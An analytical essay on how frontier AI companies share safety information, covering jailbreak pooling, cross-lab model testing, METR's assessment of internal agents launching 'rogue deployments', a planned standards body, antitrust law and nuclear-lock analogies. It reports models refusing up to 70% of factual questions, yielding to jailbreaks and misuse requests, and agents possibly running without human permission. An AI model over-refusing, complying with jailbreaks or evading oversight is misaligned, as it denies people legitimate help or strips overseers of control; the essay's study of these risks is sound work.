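The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 its members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also produced guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum credits the information-sharing agreement with concrete improvements at member firms, but it has given no figures, and it represents the companies it is praising.

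Pooling jailbreaks would help companies learn about more of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each company independently finds 30% of the jailbreaks that work on everyone's models. Six companies that pool their results would know 88% of them (1 − 0.7⁶). Adding a seventh would raise this to 92%, so the existing members would gain little, but the newcomer would go from 30% to 92%. If each company also has a 2% chance of leaking the collection in a given year, the seventh member would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 11% to 13%. The existing members would therefore take on extra risk mostly for the newcomer's benefit. That may still be worthwhile, since a disaster at the newcomer could hurt everyone, and the Forum plans to try sharing with other developers.

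The agreement covers little of what the Singularity Institute meant by a safety method. A company may use shared information for alignment research, but it hasn't agreed to share ways of giving an AI the right goals.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published most of what they learned. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, and both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards for the tests.

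In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models followed their developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests of how often models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models refused less often and made up more answers. Anthropic found o3 the most robust of the OpenAI models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, such as requests about making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

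OpenAI also learned about its own tests from the exercise. In one jailbreak test, Claude appeared to do worse than o3, but the difference disappeared once OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes. Another test replayed conversations that people had designed to trick OpenAI's models, so it could have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. OpenAI found Anthropic's tests useful partly because some covered situations it hadn't focused on, such as whistleblowing. A company that tests only its own models would have trouble noticing these problems.

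Both companies kept their unreleased models out of the exercise. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results came out, so some of the findings were about models that GPT-5 was replacing. Testing a model before its release would do more good, because the developer could still fix it, but the rival would also learn about the model before launch.

### Telling an outsider instead

A developer can avoid that problem by showing its unreleased models to someone who isn't a competitor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies would start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

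Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. It also told METR how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to shut down, and it expected the risk to grow within months.

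The companies' rivals therefore received the warning without most of the secrets behind it. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This protected its relations with them and may have had another benefit, because companies that discover they are almost level may cut back on safety to get ahead (the "curse of too much information" in the 2013 race model).

METR acknowledged weaknesses in the arrangement. The companies could not veto the public report, but they could remove their own confidential information from it. Any company could also have left the pilot silently before approving the use of its information, so the public can't tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the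 evaluation.

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a stronger version, in which outside evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News reported that Anthropic committed to this immediately, and that Altman called it a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working on-site would more easily notice things that a company hadn't thought to mention or had chosen to withhold.

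### A standards body

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The main public result was a plan for a joint standards body. Hassabis had proposed something similar in July (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). He wanted an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before release.

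The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled inside the Trump administration. They then decided to go ahead without the government, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They provisionally named the group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

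*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of that report, gives more detail about the plan. The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their existing promises. Its founders disagreed about whether it should also test models itself, since a government centre already did some of this. The possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, though the companies had not yet approached everyone on their list.

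The model for the body was FINRA, which regulates American brokers (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). But FINRA has power over brokers largely because the law requires most of them to join and a government agency supervises it. No agency would supervise the AI body, and no law would require developers to join, so a developer that disliked its standards could stay out. The founders didn't expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers at first.

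Some competitors were suspicious for the opposite reason. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wanted guardrails but objected to his competitors writing them. His worry is reasonable, because large companies would help decide which tests to require, and they can afford tests that would ruin a small company.

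The three companies had apparently not launched the body by early December 2026. Meanwhile, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had given the White House dates for a separate set of voluntary commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each promised to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its safety controls a month later. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The companies were due to hire auditors before the body meant to certify auditors existed.

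These commitments do apply to Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI business belongs to neither the Forum nor the planned body. But they mainly require companies to tell auditors about their safety work, and an auditor may not be free to share a good method with other clients.

### Is it legal to cooperate?

American antitrust law makes companies nervous about working with competitors, even on safety. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason, and judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that most safety cooperation would probably survive this test, but that the fear of an investigation is enough to deter companies. It suggests that this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models.

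Under antitrust law, the content of an agreement matters more than whether the companies call it safety. Companies can share a jailbreak without reducing what any of them sells, but agreeing to stop developing a dangerous kind of model does reduce it, and courts regard a joint limit on output as a classic restraint of trade. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but it is also one of the hardest to defend in court.

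He even sees a possible problem in OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with a careful project that gets close to AGI first, and to start helping it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but helping would presumably require the other project's consent, which would create an agreement between competitors. The charter is so vague about when this would happen that the question may never reach a judge.

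Felstead suggests that Congress amend a law that protects joint research. Under that law, a company that loses a lawsuit pays only for the actual damage instead of three times as much. The law excludes agreements to restrict output, so he would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger. He also suggests that Congress pass a law modeled on the 2015 one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. He says regulators could act without Congress by replacing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, or companies could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan.

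Lehane says OpenAI doesn't think it needs a waiver to coordinate on safety. He and Felstead could both be right if Lehane meant standards and information while Felstead is mainly worried about pauses. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. The exemption would protect much of what the Forum does. But Claims Journal describes it as covering only information, so it would not help companies that wanted to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI.

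### Secrets and distrust

Companies would withhold a lot even without antitrust law. Many safety methods are part of how a company trains its models, so it can't explain those methods in detail without also explaining the training. Even a chain of thought can be valuable, because a competitor could train its own model to imitate it. The Forum admits that information sharing quickly loses its value when companies fear legal trouble or "competitive disadvantage".

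Anthropic has gone further by restricting customers' use of its Claude Fable 5 model to develop leading AI systems, because it feared helping other developers build powerful AI without comparable safeguards. The Singularity Institute once had a similar worry about publishing its theory, but the danger is more plausible in Anthropic's case because its product can directly speed up a rival's research. The restriction also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

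Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, thinks the company's attitude to competitors undermines its influence on them. Anthropic hopes other companies will copy its safety standards. In a letter to his former colleagues, quoted in EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), he wrote that a company can hardly lead its rivals by example once it has alienated them. As an example, he cited Amodei's dismissive reference to a major safety disclosure by OpenAI. Companies have a reason to disclose less if they expect a rival to use their disclosures against them. Zarkesh also came to think he had been "far too cynical" about Altman while at Anthropic.

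This is one former employee's opinion, and Altman's response to Amodei's essay is evidence against it. Within days, Altman publicly promised to copy Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators. But this was only a promise, and it gave away little that Anthropic wasn't giving away too. Zarkesh's argument would matter more for a burdensome safety measure, because a company copying it would have to trust that its rival was really bearing the same burden.

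Pauses are the clearest example of such a measure. The July 2026 Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their AI came close to a danger limit. Some had made pausing depend on what their competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers were already very worried about AI. They may therefore have graded harshly, but the pledges were public, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

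A company can honestly make a pledge to pause conditional on what its competitors do, since pausing alone may just hand its lead to a less careful one. But it can keep that pledge only if it knows what they are doing. They are mostly unwilling to show it their strongest internal models, so it may never find out whether the condition has been met. Companies that want to make their caution depend on each other's therefore need to share more about their progress than they do now, at least with an evaluator they all trust.

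### Nuclear weapon locks

Governments have had to decide whether to help a rival make its most dangerous technology safer. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from exploding without the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. That December a Pentagon official described them in a public speech, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would install its own. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States had a selfish reason to prevent one.

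American officials were less willing to share the locks themselves. In the early 1990s the Clinton administration decided not to give the technology to China because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. According to a 2007 report in the *New York Times*, the same fear was one reason the United States didn't give it to Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001. The United States spent nearly $100 million on other kinds of security there, including fences and night-vision equipment. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

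In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that a government's success in helping a rival with safety depends on the technology as well as on its willingness to help. A simple safeguard can spread as a general idea, but a complex one needs practical knowledge that engineers have to pass on in person. The two countries' scientists must therefore trust each other, and the more closely they work together, the more secrets they may reveal. American and Russian laboratories worked this closely after the Cold War to protect nuclear material from theft, but it took years of visits and a much friendlier political climate.

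Ding's argument suggests that a developer should disclose only as much as a rival needs. A competent rival that hears of a good monitoring system can often build one itself, just as Soviet engineers could design a warhead lock without seeing an American warhead. If a method works only after months of joint engineering, the developer will have to reveal far more.

The comparison with nuclear locks has limits. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made language models more useful as well as better behaved, while a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Governments also had decades to decide about nuclear locks. With so few cases, other differences between the Soviet Union, China and Pakistan may explain the results just as well.

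### Where could rival states work together on AI?

Ben Bucknall and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They considered whether cooperation in each area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. They found that two areas, ways of verifying what an AI developer is doing and shared protocols, looked suitable for cooperation between countries such as the United States and China.

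A shared protocol might set out how to report an accident or what a safety test should include. Two countries can agree on one without showing each other any models. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, for example that a data centre isn't training a larger model than a treaty allows. A good method lets an inspector confirm the claim without learning how the model works. Both sides have good reason to develop the method together, since neither would trust a device the other had designed alone, just as Pakistan was suspicious of American locks.

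Tests for dangerous capabilities are riskier to share by the same criteria. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon has to contain some of the knowledge they would need. A rival government could also learn from the results what the model could be used for. Two countries could safely agree on how to run such a test, with each keeping its own questions secret, but each would then have to trust the other's reported results.

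Verification matters more as agreements become more ambitious. Amodei's essay described several possible agreements with authoritarian governments, starting with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself would be harder still. Each side might keep to the ban out of self-interest even if nobody checked. But a country that secretly broke the limit on self-improvement could gain a large lead, so its rival would want proof of compliance.

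### Which ideas can a developer hand over?

A safety idea is easiest to share when the recipient can use it without further help and learns little else from it. It should go to fewer people if it would also help an attacker or show a competitor how advanced the developer's AI is. The table applies this to the examples above, roughly from the safest to share to the most dangerous. This order is a judgement, and particular cases will differ.

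| Safety idea | What else the recipient gains | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| The general warning about AGI | Almost nothing new by 2026 | Everyone |
| Procedures for testing and for reporting accidents | Very little | Everyone, including rival states |
| Ways to verify a promise | Some idea of how to evade inspection | Rival states, preferably as joint designers |
| Working jailbreaks | A way to attack models that still have the flaw | Other developers first, and the public after a fix |
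| Training methods that also make models more useful | A better product | Developers likely to adopt the safety benefit too |
| Evidence of what an unreleased model can do | Knowledge of the developer's lead | An independent evaluator, and anyone who needs to prepare defences |
| Detailed tests for help with weapons | Some of the dangerous knowledge | Government testers and a few vetted developers |
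| The model itself, for close inspection | Everything | Inspectors on the developer's premises |

The general warning is at the top of the table now because the people it might attract to the field have already heard it. It would have been lower in 2010, when it was still news to many investors and may have drawn some of them into building AGI.

Training methods are the hardest to decide whether to share, because they can make a model both more useful and safer. If a rival would take the added usefulness and ignore the safety benefit, a developer does better to withhold the method. With RLHF, the usefulness and the safety benefit mostly came together, so sharing it is easier to defend.

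A developer can often make an idea safer to share by giving less detail. Anthropic could advise every competitor to monitor a model's reasoning as well as its output, without sharing its own monitor. Competitors would have to build their own monitors, and might do it badly, but Anthropic wouldn't have to reveal anything about Claude.
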